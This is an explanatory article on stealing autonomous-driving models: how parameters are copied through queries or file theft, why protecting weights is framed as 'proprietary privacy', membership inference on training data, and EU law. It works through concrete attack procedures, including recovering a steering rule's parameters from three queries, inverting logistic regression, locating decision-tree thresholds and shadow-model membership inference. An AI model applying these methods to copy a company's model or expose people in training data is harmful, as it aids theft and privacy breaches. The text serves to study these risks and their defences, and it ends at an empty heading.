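# Stealing driving models: how trained parameters are copied, why this is called a privacy problem, and how well the defences work

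## What does it mean to steal a driving model?

A driving model is software, usually a neural network, that turns the readings of a car's sensors into decisions about how to drive. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set by training or manual tuning. Companies spend heavily on setting these numbers and seldom publish them. Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of such a model, or recovering its parameters, by observing its behaviour. The attacker sends inputs to the model or watches it in use, records its outputs, and trains or fits another model to reproduce them. This leaves the original intact, so its makers may never notice.

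### One camera frame through the driving stack

The driving stack is all the software between a car's sensors and its steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its classical form as a pipeline of separate modules, each of which passes its result to the next. Suppose a forward camera records one frame of a wet street in the evening, with a cyclist ahead, a row of parked cars, and a billboard on the right showing a life-size picture of a lorry.

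Perception comes first and turns the frame into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, mostly using neural networks. In this frame, the detector finds the cyclist and the parked cars but mislabels the billboard as a lorry. The detector's weights come from training on large numbers of labelled images, so a rival who obtained the weights could skip much of the collecting and labelling. Engineers set a few values by hand, such as the confidence below which the software discards a detection.

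Localisation estimates where the car is. It combines satellite positioning, wheel sensors and inertial sensors with a stored map, often using a filter, a formula that weighs each new measurement against the car's predicted position. Engineers often tune the weight given to each sensor by hand. There are far fewer of these weights than the millions of numbers in a detector, but finding good values takes test drives, so copying them would save a rival work.

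The prediction module then forecasts where everyone else will be over the next several seconds. It too is usually a neural network, and a rival would want both its weights and the recorded traffic used to train it. Because of the detector's mistake, the forecast now includes a lorry at the kerb that might pull out.

Planning chooses a path and a speed. Most of the handwork in a classical stack goes into this module, in rules for particular situations and settings that trade comfort and progress against clearance. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers may spend years adding rules for rare cases, which is time a rival would hope to save. In this example, the planner slows the car and moves it a little to the left, away from the lorry that isn't there. Control, the last module, converts the plan into steering angle, throttle and braking. Its settings suit one vehicle's mass and tyres, so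 they are probably the least useful part of the stack to anyone building a different car.

The basic structure of a driving system is not secret. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that open-source systems such as Baidu's Apollo and Autoware use the same division into perception, planning and control. A rival can download an architecture, but a particular company's trained and tuned parameters are harder to obtain, and Xie and colleagues count them among its proprietary secrets.

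### Single-network designs

The industry has been moving away from this division of labour. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced everything between the camera input and the vehicle's controls with one neural network, eliminating thousands of lines of hand-written code. Engineers train such a network end to end, which means they compare its final output with what a competent human driver did and adjust parameters throughout the network, including those that process raw pixels, to reduce the difference. Further training, much of it in simulation, rewards safe behaviour in situations that human driving records rarely contain.

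Tesla keeps its network private, so the design is easier to follow in Alpamayo, which NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes as an open family of driving models. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. A vision-language model, the sort of network behind chatbots that accept pictures, first writes a driving decision and its causes. For the wet street, this might be "slow down, a lorry may pull out". A second network, the action expert, uses the first network's internal state to refine random noise, step by step, into values for acceleration and curvature. Software then converts these into a path. In Alpamayo 2 Super, the vision-language part alone has 32 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

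Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design somewhere between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, a vision-language model for rare and complicated scenes, and a decoder that turns the results of both into predictions and trajectories. Training signals flow through the whole system, but the encoder also produces an explicit list of objects, and a separate layer on the car checks each trajectory before use. In an interview cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system trained this way can still have modules.

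When a driving system is a single network, a thief can get most of its value by copying one set of weights, which holds what used to be spread across separate modules and rules. But there are fewer places to intercept useful data inside the system, because the numbers passed between a network's layers mean little outside it, unlike a list of objects, which any engineer can interpret.

Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run on a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models for the car. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and much model extraction is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. Because the car runs only the student, anyone who copies a model from a Waymo car, by any method, gets the student.

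### Targets, queries and copies

The target model is the model an attacker wants to copy. Its owner is the company that built it, even if someone else owns the car it runs in. A query is one input given to the target model, whose output the attacker records. The copy is the model the attacker trains, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the substitute model. Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021), who work at an engineering subsidiary of Bosch, describe the basic attack in *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*. The attacker sends many queries, stores each input with its output, and trains the copy on these pairs. The outputs serve as labels that the attacker would otherwise have had to pay people to produce.

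An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can see its parameters. Lekkala and colleagues use "grey-box" for access in between, where the attacker knows something about the model or its subject matter and chooses queries accordingly. A black-box detector might return only the label "lorry", the label with a confidence score, or scores for every label it can assign. Fuller answers are generally more useful to an attacker.

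Attackers also differ in what they want the copy to be good at. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three goals, and the billboard example shows how they differ. In a test of 100 images, the detector labels 98 correctly and calls the billboard a lorry in the other two.

- Accuracy extraction aims at a copy that is good at the task. A copy that labels all 100 images correctly scores 100% on accuracy, though it agrees with the target on only 98.
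- Fidelity extraction aims at a copy that gives the target's answers, errors included. A copy that also calls the billboard a lorry, and matches the target elsewhere, scores 98% on accuracy and 100% on fidelity.
- Functional equivalence requires agreement on every possible input, including images that no road would ever produce, such as coloured static. The second copy may well fail here, since 100 ordinary street scenes reveal nothing about its answers to static.

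Let *f* be the target, *g* the copy, *x* an input and *y* the correct answer. Accuracy is the probability that *g(x)* = *y*, and fidelity is the probability that *g(x)* agrees with *f(x)*, each over some chosen range of inputs. Functional equivalence requires *g(x)* = *f(x)* for all *x*. Jagielski and colleagues measure agreement by counting matching labels, but a steering command is a number, and two models will rarely produce exactly the same one. Measuring the fidelity of a copied driving policy (a model that maps the driving situation to an action) therefore requires choosing how far apart two commands can be and still count as agreeing, and a looser tolerance makes the copy look more faithful.

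A company that wants a working detector would prefer the first copy. Someone who wants to make other people's cars brake would prefer the second, because they could exploit the billboard error. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive "theft" and the second "reconnaissance".

Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the owner's model. Many networks use a component called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and the constant term that feed a ReLU, then halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's output unchanged. Countless different sets of weights therefore produce the same behaviour, and an attacker who sees only that behaviour cannot tell which set the owner's model uses.

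### Who can observe what

How far an attacker gets depends a good deal on where that attacker stands.

| Observer | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a cloud service | Chooses every input | Receives the model's answers, perhaps with scores |
| Car's owner with tools | May record the sensor data, or feed in other data | May read commands inside the car; also holds the computer that stores the weights |
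| Passenger with sensors | Films roughly the same scene with another camera | Measures how the car moves |
| Driver following behind | Sees part of the scene from a different place | Sees path, speed and brake lights |
| Insider at the company | May have the training data and test logs | May have the weights themselves |

In the billboard example, a cloud customer who uploads the frame gets back "lorry", and can upload it a hundred more times with small changes to find out what triggers the error. The passenger feels the car slow down and drift left. The driver behind sees brake lights and can't easily tell whether the billboard, the cyclist or a red light further on caused the braking.

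Newer designs add to an outside observer's difficulty. Alpamayo's output depends on the car's recent motion as well as the current images, so one frame is only part of a query. Its action expert also starts from random noise, so it may produce slightly different paths for the same street on different runs. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that the default setting produces only one path at a time.

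Most published attacks nonetheless assume an attacker who queries the model as a cloud customer. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, a company offers a model over the internet, customers typically pay per query, and the attacker poses as one of them. The public first got access to commercial models largely through such services, and the setup is convenient for research because anyone can reproduce it with a model of their own. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise judge that extraction relies mainly on repeated remote queries and that its success depends on what the interface exposes.

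Driving models mostly run inside the car, where they have to react in real time. Waymo designs its student models for onboard use. In July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were running an early version 15 of Full Self-Driving on the standard computer that Tesla fits in customers' cars, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). An image can reach a model in such a car only through the camera, unless someone has opened up the computer and found another way in.

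Experiments on automotive models often overlook what access an attacker would have. Lekkala and colleagues present theirs as an attack on a car's camera system, but they simulate the camera by generating synthetic inputs and sending them to the model, which is the same access a cloud customer has. Their results apply to an owner who can inject data into the car's computer, and much less to a passenger or a driver in the next lane.

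### Copied files and unlocked features

An insider who takes the weights file, or a car's owner who reads it from the onboard storage, has stolen a driving model, but not by extraction. Neither needs to query the model, and the copy matches the original in every parameter, so it also reproduces the billboard error. If the company has encrypted the file, the thief also needs the key. The literature draws this distinction loosely. Gupta and Passerone classify insider theft of trained weights as "data exfiltration", but their list of extraction methods also includes unauthorised access to model files.

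Side-channel attacks are closer to extraction because, like queries, they use information that escapes while the model runs. An attacker can work out a network's structure, and sometimes its parameters, from physical traces of its computation, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. However, the attacker generally needs access to the hardware or a place near it.

Unlocking a paid feature is different from copying the model. Some carmakers install driving software in every car and charge to switch it on, and an owner who defeats the payment check can use the model without paying. The maker loses a fee, but the owner does not get a copy of the weights, learns nothing about them, and cannot move them to another car. The two acts may require some of the same tools, though, and someone with enough access to the computer to bypass the payment check may be close to reaching the weights.

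## Why call the protection of parameters a privacy problem?

Xie and colleagues count it as a loss of privacy when a rival copies a driving model, although the damage looks commercial. Their 2022 survey sorts the privacy risks of autonomous vehicles into three levels, one of which includes the owner's parameters.

### Individual, population and proprietary privacy

*Individual privacy* concerns identifiable people, inside the car or outside it. A car's records can reveal a driver's working hours and usual routes, and heart-rate readings from the cabin can reveal an illness that would interest an insurer. *Population privacy* concerns facts about a group or place that appear only when many people's data is pooled, such as the location of important infrastructure in a city. Deleting one driver's records does little to protect population privacy, because everyone else's records show the same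 pattern. Sometimes the service needs the sensitive pattern to work, as route planning depends on knowing where people go.

*Proprietary privacy* concerns what the company has built: its algorithms and its models' structure, parameters and training settings. Xie and colleagues argue that these models are among the most expensive investments a self-driving company makes, so a leak is a serious threat to the company. Their scheme also includes individual and population privacy, which concern the world outside the driving system.

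However, drivers and pedestrians may want protection from the company that collects data about them, whereas the company wants to protect its parameters from its rivals and sometimes from the people who bought its cars.

The survey gives proprietary privacy a formal definition. Take a family of possible target models, *F*, and one member of it, *f*. The attacker observes *f* through an oracle, *O*, which stands for whatever channel is open, such as a prediction service or the timing of the car's computer. The attack, *A*, turns these observations into guessed parameters, and those parameters define a copy, *g*. A distance *d(f, g)* measures how much the copy differs from the target. The definition also needs two small numbers: ε, the distance below which a copy counts as close, and δ, the tolerated probability of a close copy. The survey prints the condition for privacy as:

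Pr[*d(f, g)* < ε] > 1 − δ

This can't be what Xie and colleagues meant. With δ at 1%, it would call a family of models private when the attack produces a close copy more than 99% of the time. The condition should be:

Pr[*d(f, g)* < ε] ≤ δ

The attack then produces a close copy with probability at most δ. The most likely explanation is that someone reversed the inequality sign inside the brackets.

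The survey's appendix gives two ways to measure the distance. The measure for fidelity is the average disagreement between copy and target, which for a classifier is the share of inputs they label differently. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the corrected condition means that the attack gets below 5% disagreement on at most 1% of target models.

The distance for accuracy depends on the target's accuracy minus the copy's, but the printed formula contains another error, since it takes the smaller of that difference and zero. If the target scores 98% and the copy 90%, the distance is zero, as though the copy were as accurate as the target. Taking the larger value instead gives 0.08, and still gives zero for a copy that matches or beats the target.

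Even when corrected, the definition guarantees less than the word "privacy" suggests. It covers one attack through one channel, so a better attack can still copy a model that meets it. Its probability is taken over a family of models, so the model in a particular car may be one of the few left unprotected. Under the accuracy distance, an equally good detector counts as a "close copy" even if a rival trained it from scratch without ever looking at the target. The owner's model then fails the test although nothing has leaked from it. To measure leakage, the definition would have to compare the copy with what the attacker could have built without the oracle.

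### Can a company have privacy?

In ordinary usage, privacy belongs to people. A company can have secrets, and trade secret law protects valuable ones, but a company has no body, home or family life to shield from view. It can sell or license its parameters, and if a thief takes them, money can in principle compensate for the loss, whereas money cannot restore the privacy of someone whose visits to a cancer clinic have become known.

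European data protection law makes the same distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects "natural persons", meaning human beings. *Recital 14 Not Applicable to Legal Persons*, on gdpr-info.eu, excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details. A company therefore cannot use the GDPR on its own behalf to protect its weights.

In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company can have "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2004 that it might have overcharged the government under a programme for schools and libraries. CompTel, a trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors, then requested the investigation file under the Act. The FCC withheld pricing data under an exemption for trade secrets and commercial information, and details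 about individual employees under an exemption for "personal privacy". AT&T argued that the second exemption should cover the company too, because the law defines "person" to include corporations and "personal" must therefore include them as well.

The US Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have “Personal Privacy” Interests* (2011) reports that the decision was unanimous. The justices reasoned that an adjective typically reflects the meaning of its noun but sometimes acquires its own, and that people often use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related. Congress had also written a separate exemption for commercial secrets, in different words.

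The ruling, reproduced in *US Freedom of Information Act* (2011), interprets only one phrase in one statute and leaves open whether companies have privacy interests under the constitution or the common law. However, it cites the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, under which a corporation has no personal right of privacy. In 1971, a comment in the *Duke Law Journal* proposed corporate privacy as a remedy for industrial espionage, but American courts have repeatedly refused to extend the common-law right to companies.

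Nobody in the AT&T case denied that the company had secrets worth protecting, and the FCC did protect its pricing data. The dispute was over whether the company could also claim a protection designed for people. The same question arises with parameters, and it matters in practice because a privacy claim helps justify refusing other people's requests for information. A crash investigator may want to examine a driving model, and so may a pedestrian who suspects that its training data includes her face. If the model's owner can call the parameters private, a refusal sounds like respect for a right, even when it works against people whose data the owner holds.

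The word "privacy" can be defended here because computer scientists often use it for any limit on what an observer can infer, and because attacks on parameters and on personal data share many of their tools. But "confidentiality" also describes such limits, without implying that a company is a person. Gupta and Passerone's survey of vehicle vision systems uses that term. It treats model extraction and attacks on training data as separate threats, and assesses both by their effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

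So the objection works against the idea that a company has privacy of its own, but not against the argument that parameters should be kept secret because they contain traces of the people in the training data.

### How a model gives away its training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training records, so the model usually performs somewhat better on those records than on similar ones it wasn't trained on. Membership inference uses this gap to work out whether a given record was in the training data.

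Suppose a company uses trips on a hospital shuttle to train a model that predicts a vehicle's next turn. An attacker has one person's route from a leaked phone log and wants to know whether that person used the shuttle. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the usual method.

1. The attacker trains a set of comparison models, called shadow models, on similar trips. Half of them have this route in their training data and half do not.
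2. The attacker measures each model's loss on the route. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Here it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the turn the vehicle really took.
3. The models trained with the route have an average loss of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The models trained without it have an average loss of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.15. In terms of probability, the typical prediction is about 0.86 with the route and 0.55 without it.
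4. The attacker queries the target model, which gives the correct turn a probability of 0.82. Its loss is 0.20.
5. The attacker compares the two explanations. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.20 is about 64 times likelier when the route was in the training data.

How much the attacker learns also depends on what they believed beforehand. If they thought the person was equally likely to have used the shuttle or not, they can now be about 98% sure that the person used it. If they had picked the route from a set of routes in which only one in a thousand belonged to a shuttle user, the probability rises only to about 6%.

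Attackers use shadow models because some records are easy to predict. A trip along a straight motorway would produce a low loss whether or not the model had trained on it, so an attacker who flagged every record with a low loss would wrongly identify many as training data. Xie and colleagues describe attacks that need only one shadow model, and others that work when the target returns only a label. In the label-only attacks, the attacker gradually alters the input and measures how much alteration it takes to change the label, which tends to be more for training records.

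The harm is limited because the attacker must already have the record. Membership in the shuttle data is revealing because it suggests that someone was a patient. Learning that a detector was trained on a particular photograph of a high street would usually reveal much less, unless the photograph's inclusion showed who took it or why.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct something about the training data without starting from a known record. In an early example in Xie and colleagues' survey, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked simple face-recognition models. They repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence score for a chosen person, which produced an average version of that person's face. This worked because each person was a separate category. A driving detector puts every pedestrian into one category, so the same attack would at best produce a generic pedestrian. Later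 attacks on deeper networks used image generators trained on public photographs to keep the results realistic, which makes it harder to tell how much of the picture came from the target model rather than the generator.

Memorisation goes further, because the model can reproduce a training record exactly or almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues tested this by planting random sequences in the training text of language models and then recovering them. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), repeated prompting can also make language models and image generators reproduce items from their training data. In a driving company, the most exposed models are probably those that produce text or pictures, including generators of artificial street scenes for training. A detector that returns boxes and labels cannot directly output a face.

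### Does a stolen copy leak as much as the original?

Someone with the weights file can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can run the model as often as they like without the owner noticing. They can also look at its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and at its gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change to reduce the loss on a record. These changes tend to be small for a record the model has already learned well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports that membership inference becomes stronger when an attacker can see weights, gradients or activations. Gradients also help with inversion, because they show directly how to alter an image to raise the model's confidence.

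A stolen weights file is identical to the original, so it leaks exactly as much about the people in the training records. A copy made by queries is trained only on the attacker's inputs and the target's answers, so traces of a person in the owner's training records can reach it only through those answers.

Distillation seems to leave some traces of the original training data in the copy. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes an attack by Liu and colleagues that depends on these traces. The attacker trains a copy on the target's outputs, saves it after each pass through the data, and records how its loss on the suspect record changes across the saved versions. The attacker does the same with a shadow model whose training data they know, to learn what the losses look like for records that were in the training data.

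Copying also reduces the computation needed for membership inference. The strongest earlier attacks trained hundreds of shadow models independently of the target. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small number of models to imitate the target closely, and they report much better results with less than 5% of the computation. This supports a remark by Xie and colleagues that a high-fidelity copy makes membership inference and model inversion easier. An accuracy copy is probably less useful, because it need not reproduce the small differences in confidence that reveal which records were used in training.

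Distillation can also protect people's privacy. Xie and colleagues describe a method called PATE, in which a company splits its data among many "teacher" models and trains a "student" on their votes, with random noise added to the counts. Each record affects only one teacher, so it can hardly change what the student learns. How much a copy made from a model's answers leaks therefore depends on how detailed those answers are and how strongly they depend on single records. To measure this leakage, researchers would need to run the same membership test on a driving model and on copies of it, tuning the attack separately for each. Without that comparison, nobody can conclude that a copy leaks as much as the original or that it leaks nothing.

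PATE belongs to a wider family of methods that provide differential privacy, which protects people without relying on secrecy. A training procedure has this property if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. For two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models, the condition is:

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*] + δ

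The definition of proprietary privacy also uses ε and δ, but here they limit what any attack can learn, even if the attacker has the weights. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, the evidence in the shuttle example could multiply the odds of membership by at most 2.7, instead of 64. An attacker who put the chance of membership at 0.1% before the attack would put it below 0.3% afterwards.

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters and adding noise at each training step. The noise reduces accuracy, and Xie and colleagues warn that protecting every component of a driving stack this way would hurt performance badly. The basic guarantee also covers only single records, but a pedestrian may appear in hundreds of frames. It doesn't hide facts about a whole population either. Keeping the weights secret may still be useful where the noise would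 reduce accuracy too much, but secrecy protects the data only until someone steals the weights.

### Evidence from driving data

There is little published evidence that driving models leak personal data. Much of what researchers know about faces, number plates and routes comes from studying recordings rather than trained models. The survey by Xie and colleagues cites work by Punhani and colleagues, who extracted plates, pedestrians' faces and vehicle locations from such recordings and combined them in an attack on privacy. Other work in the survey shows that pedestrians can be identified from their locations and a little outside information, and that blurring a face gives little protection when the person's clothing is still recognisable from one recording to the next. These findings show that a stolen archive of driving video would be dangerous, but not how much of the archive can be recovered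 from a detector's weights.

*Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) comes closer, applying membership inference to four models that generate artificial traces of people's or vehicles' movements. Two of the models pair a generator with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real traces from generated ones. For these two, the attack uses the discriminator's output, because the discriminator may score the real traces it was trained on as more realistic than new real ones.

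The other two are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The attacker, who needs white-box access, adds known noise to a suspect trace, has the model predict that noise, and averages the squared error over several noise levels. A small error suggests that the trace was in the training data. The method is relevant to newer driving models because Alpamayo's action expert also turns random noise into a path, so someone with its weights could probably calculate a similar score for a recorded drive. But results for trace generators may not carry over to driving stacks.

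Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies such models and distinguishes between single moments and whole trajectories. Each moment consists of an observation, an instruction and an action. A trajectory counts as a member if at least a chosen share of its moments, ρ, was in the training data. If 80 of a drive's 100 recorded moments were in the training data, the drive is a member when ρ is 0.75 but not when ρ is 1.

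In driving data, whole trajectories are a more worrying target than single frames, because a complete drive can show where someone lives and where they went, while one frame of a wet street may reveal little about anyone. An attacker can also combine weak evidence from many frames, although neighbouring frames are so alike that a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

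### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR may apply to a company's weights if they contain information about people, though it does not protect the company's secrets. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The EDPB's role is to keep countries applying the regulation consistently.

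Under the opinion, a model is not automatically anonymous because it stores numbers instead of records. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities must therefore judge each model on its own facts. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the probability of extracting personal data directly from the model and the probability of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

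This test is demanding because it applies to "every person". The study of trajectory generators grades its attacks by the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model could do well on that average and still expose one driver with an unusual route. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

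Under the opinion, keeping parameters secret helps protect people because restricted access makes extraction less likely. Authorities may therefore reach a different conclusion about an internal model that only employees can use than about a public one. A driving model falls between these cases. The owner does not publish the weights, but every car it sells contains them, sometimes for a decade or more, and it does not control the people who have those cars. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider unintended disclosure, so a company that calls its model anonymous because the storage is locked has to account for the lock failing. It also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone who has direct access. For example, rounding confidence scores does not hinder a thief who already has the weights.

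Owners have a strong reason to want their models to count as anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's later operation, even if the company used personal data unlawfully to train it, if the company can show that it then made the model anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. If personal data remains in the weights, the GDPR also applies when the model is used, and theft of the file could be a breach of personal data as well as a commercial loss.

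A proposed change to the GDPR would have made whether weights count as personal data depend more on who holds them. Under the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the regulation would not cover data held by someone who could not identify a person from it by means they were reasonably likely to use. The proposal drew on *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under this change, the same weights might be personal data for the company, which has the original recordings, but not for a thief who could not connect them to anyone.

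The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they complained that it described what personal data is not and was likely to add to legal uncertainty. A leaked compromise text from the member states removed the definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council's text of 21 May also removed it. On 11 June 2026, this part of the Omnibus was still before the Council, and the existing definition of personal data remained in force.

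### When secrecy protects people and when it protects only the company

"Proprietary privacy" can thus mean several things. Xie and colleagues define it to mean that an attack seldom produces a close copy, and anyone can use that definition without deciding whether companies have privacy. A stronger claim is that keeping parameters secret protects the people in the training data. Whether it does depends on the model and the attacker. A company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, whether or not its weights contain information about people. The table shows how much these interests can differ.

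| Model | Company's interest in secrecy | Interest of people in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned localisation filter | Saves its makers' tuning work from rivals | Almost none, since a few sensor weights can hold very little about a person |
| Detector trained only on computer-generated streets | May be large | None, if no real recordings went into the simulator |
| Open model such as Alpamayo | Small, because anyone can download the weights | Depends on what the weights retain, and secrecy cannot help |
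| Closed model trained on customers' video | Large | Possibly large, and secrecy helps until the weights leak |

For the closed model, the two interests can also conflict. A customer who wants to know whether the model retains her journeys may need tests that require white-box access, and the company can refuse them on grounds of secrecy. Even a positive result may not settle the matter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in a paper that the EDPB cites, argue that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data, because it is hard to establish how often the test would give a positive result for a model that was not trained on the record. Still, outside testers could look for journeys that the model reproduces, and a company could give them the weights under a duty of confidence without publishing anything a rival could use.

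## How is a model copied from its answers?

An attacker can copy a model by calculating its parameters from its answers, or by training another model to give the same answers. The calculation can be exact, but by late 2026 it had worked only on networks far smaller than those in a modern car. Attackers usually imitate large networks instead.

### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a lane-keeping program uses this steering rule:

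*s* = *a* × *e* + *b* × *h* + *c*

Here *e* is the car's distance to the left of the lane's centre, in metres, and *h* is the angle by which the car points to the left, in degrees. The output *s* is the steering angle to the right, also in degrees. The constant *c* might correct for a slightly misaligned wheel. An attacker who knows the form of the rule needs three queries to find its parameters.

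1. The attacker enters *e* = 0 and *h* = 0, and the rule returns 0.2. The other two terms are zero, so *c* is 0.2.
2. The attacker enters *e* = 1 and *h* = 0, and the rule returns 3.2. Subtracting *c* leaves 3, which is *a*.
3. The attacker enters *e* = 0 and *h* = 5, and the rule returns 4.2. Subtracting *c* leaves 4, so *b* is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

The attacker can now predict the steering in every situation. Less convenient query values would also work, because any three queries give three equations in three unknowns, which have a single solution unless the three points lie on one line in a plot of *e* against *h*. If rounding or sensor noise makes the answers inexact, the attacker can collect more of them and look for the parameters that fit best.

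Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied the same idea to logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a car should brake. It multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant *β*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w·x* + *β*)))

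The squeezing is easy to undo, because ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *β*. For example, a probability of 0.9 means the total was 2.20. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation, and *d* + 1 queries are enough to find all *d* + 1 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on public data and then copied them, using 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. On Google's prediction service, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of training data.

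Hand-written planning rules often form a decision tree, a series of checks, such as whether the gap to the car ahead is under two seconds, with a fixed answer at the end of each path. A tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for the jumps. The exact confidence score at the end of a path often identifies that path, so the attacker can change one input at a time and watch for a new score. By halving the range with each query, the attacker can locate a threshold between zero and four seconds to within a hundredth of a second in about nine queries. Two trees on BigML, another prediction service, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy exactly.

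With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to adjust guessed parameters until they reproduce the recorded probabilities, which is the same procedure as training a copy. The adjustment can get stuck at parameters that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 530 queries still gave a perfect match on the test inputs. A larger model, a neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, was harder to copy. After 2,225 queries the copy agreed with it on 98.7% of test inputs, and reaching 99.96% took 11,125 queries.

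### Training a copy

A useful copy only has to behave well on the inputs a car meets on the road, so it can have different parameters and a different architecture from the original. Recovering the original parameters would be impractical for a large model. At one query per parameter and ten camera frames a second, collecting enough answers for the 32 billion parameters in Alpamayo 2 Super's vision-language part would take about a century, and the resulting equations would be too complicated to solve.

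Imitation can also work with fewer queries than the model has parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, and the copy's probabilities differed from the target's by roughly a thousandth. But that model had no hidden layers, so it was much simpler than a deep network of the same size.

In the basic attack, the attacker records the target's answers and trains the copy on them, usually over several rounds. After each round, the attacker uses the results to choose a more informative batch of inputs. According to Zhao and colleagues, this repetition reduces the total number of queries. Some attackers instead send all their queries at once.

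The loss that this training reduces depends on what the target returns. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the target gives to class *k*, and *q*ₖ the probability that the copy gives to it. When the attacker sees all the probabilities, a common choice is:

*L* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

When the attacker sees only the target's label *y*, the loss reduces to:

*L* = −ln *q*ᵧ

Suppose the target gives a blurred figure a probability of 0.70 of being a cyclist, 0.25 of being a motorcyclist and 0.05 of being a pedestrian. One copy gives the same probabilities, while another gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. If the attacker has only the label "cyclist", both copies have a loss of 0.36, so this example doesn't show which is closer to the target. With the full probabilities, their losses are 0.75 and 0.91, and training pushes the second copy towards rating a motorcyclist as more likely than a pedestrian. Training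 on labels also tends to make a copy overconfident, because the loss keeps falling until the probability of "cyclist" reaches 1.

In the braking model, an attacker who sees a probability of 0.9 can work out that the weighted total is 2.20, but one who sees only the label "brake" learns just that the total is above zero. To learn as much from labels, the attacker has to change the input until the label flips, then narrow down where it flips. Withholding the probabilities therefore slows copying but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using labels alone could need up to 100 times as many queries, but still produced copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of inputs.

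For an output such as a steering angle, the attacker can use the squared difference between the two answers as the loss. Object detectors return lists of boxes and complete driving policies return whole paths, so they need more elaborate losses.

### Where the queries come from

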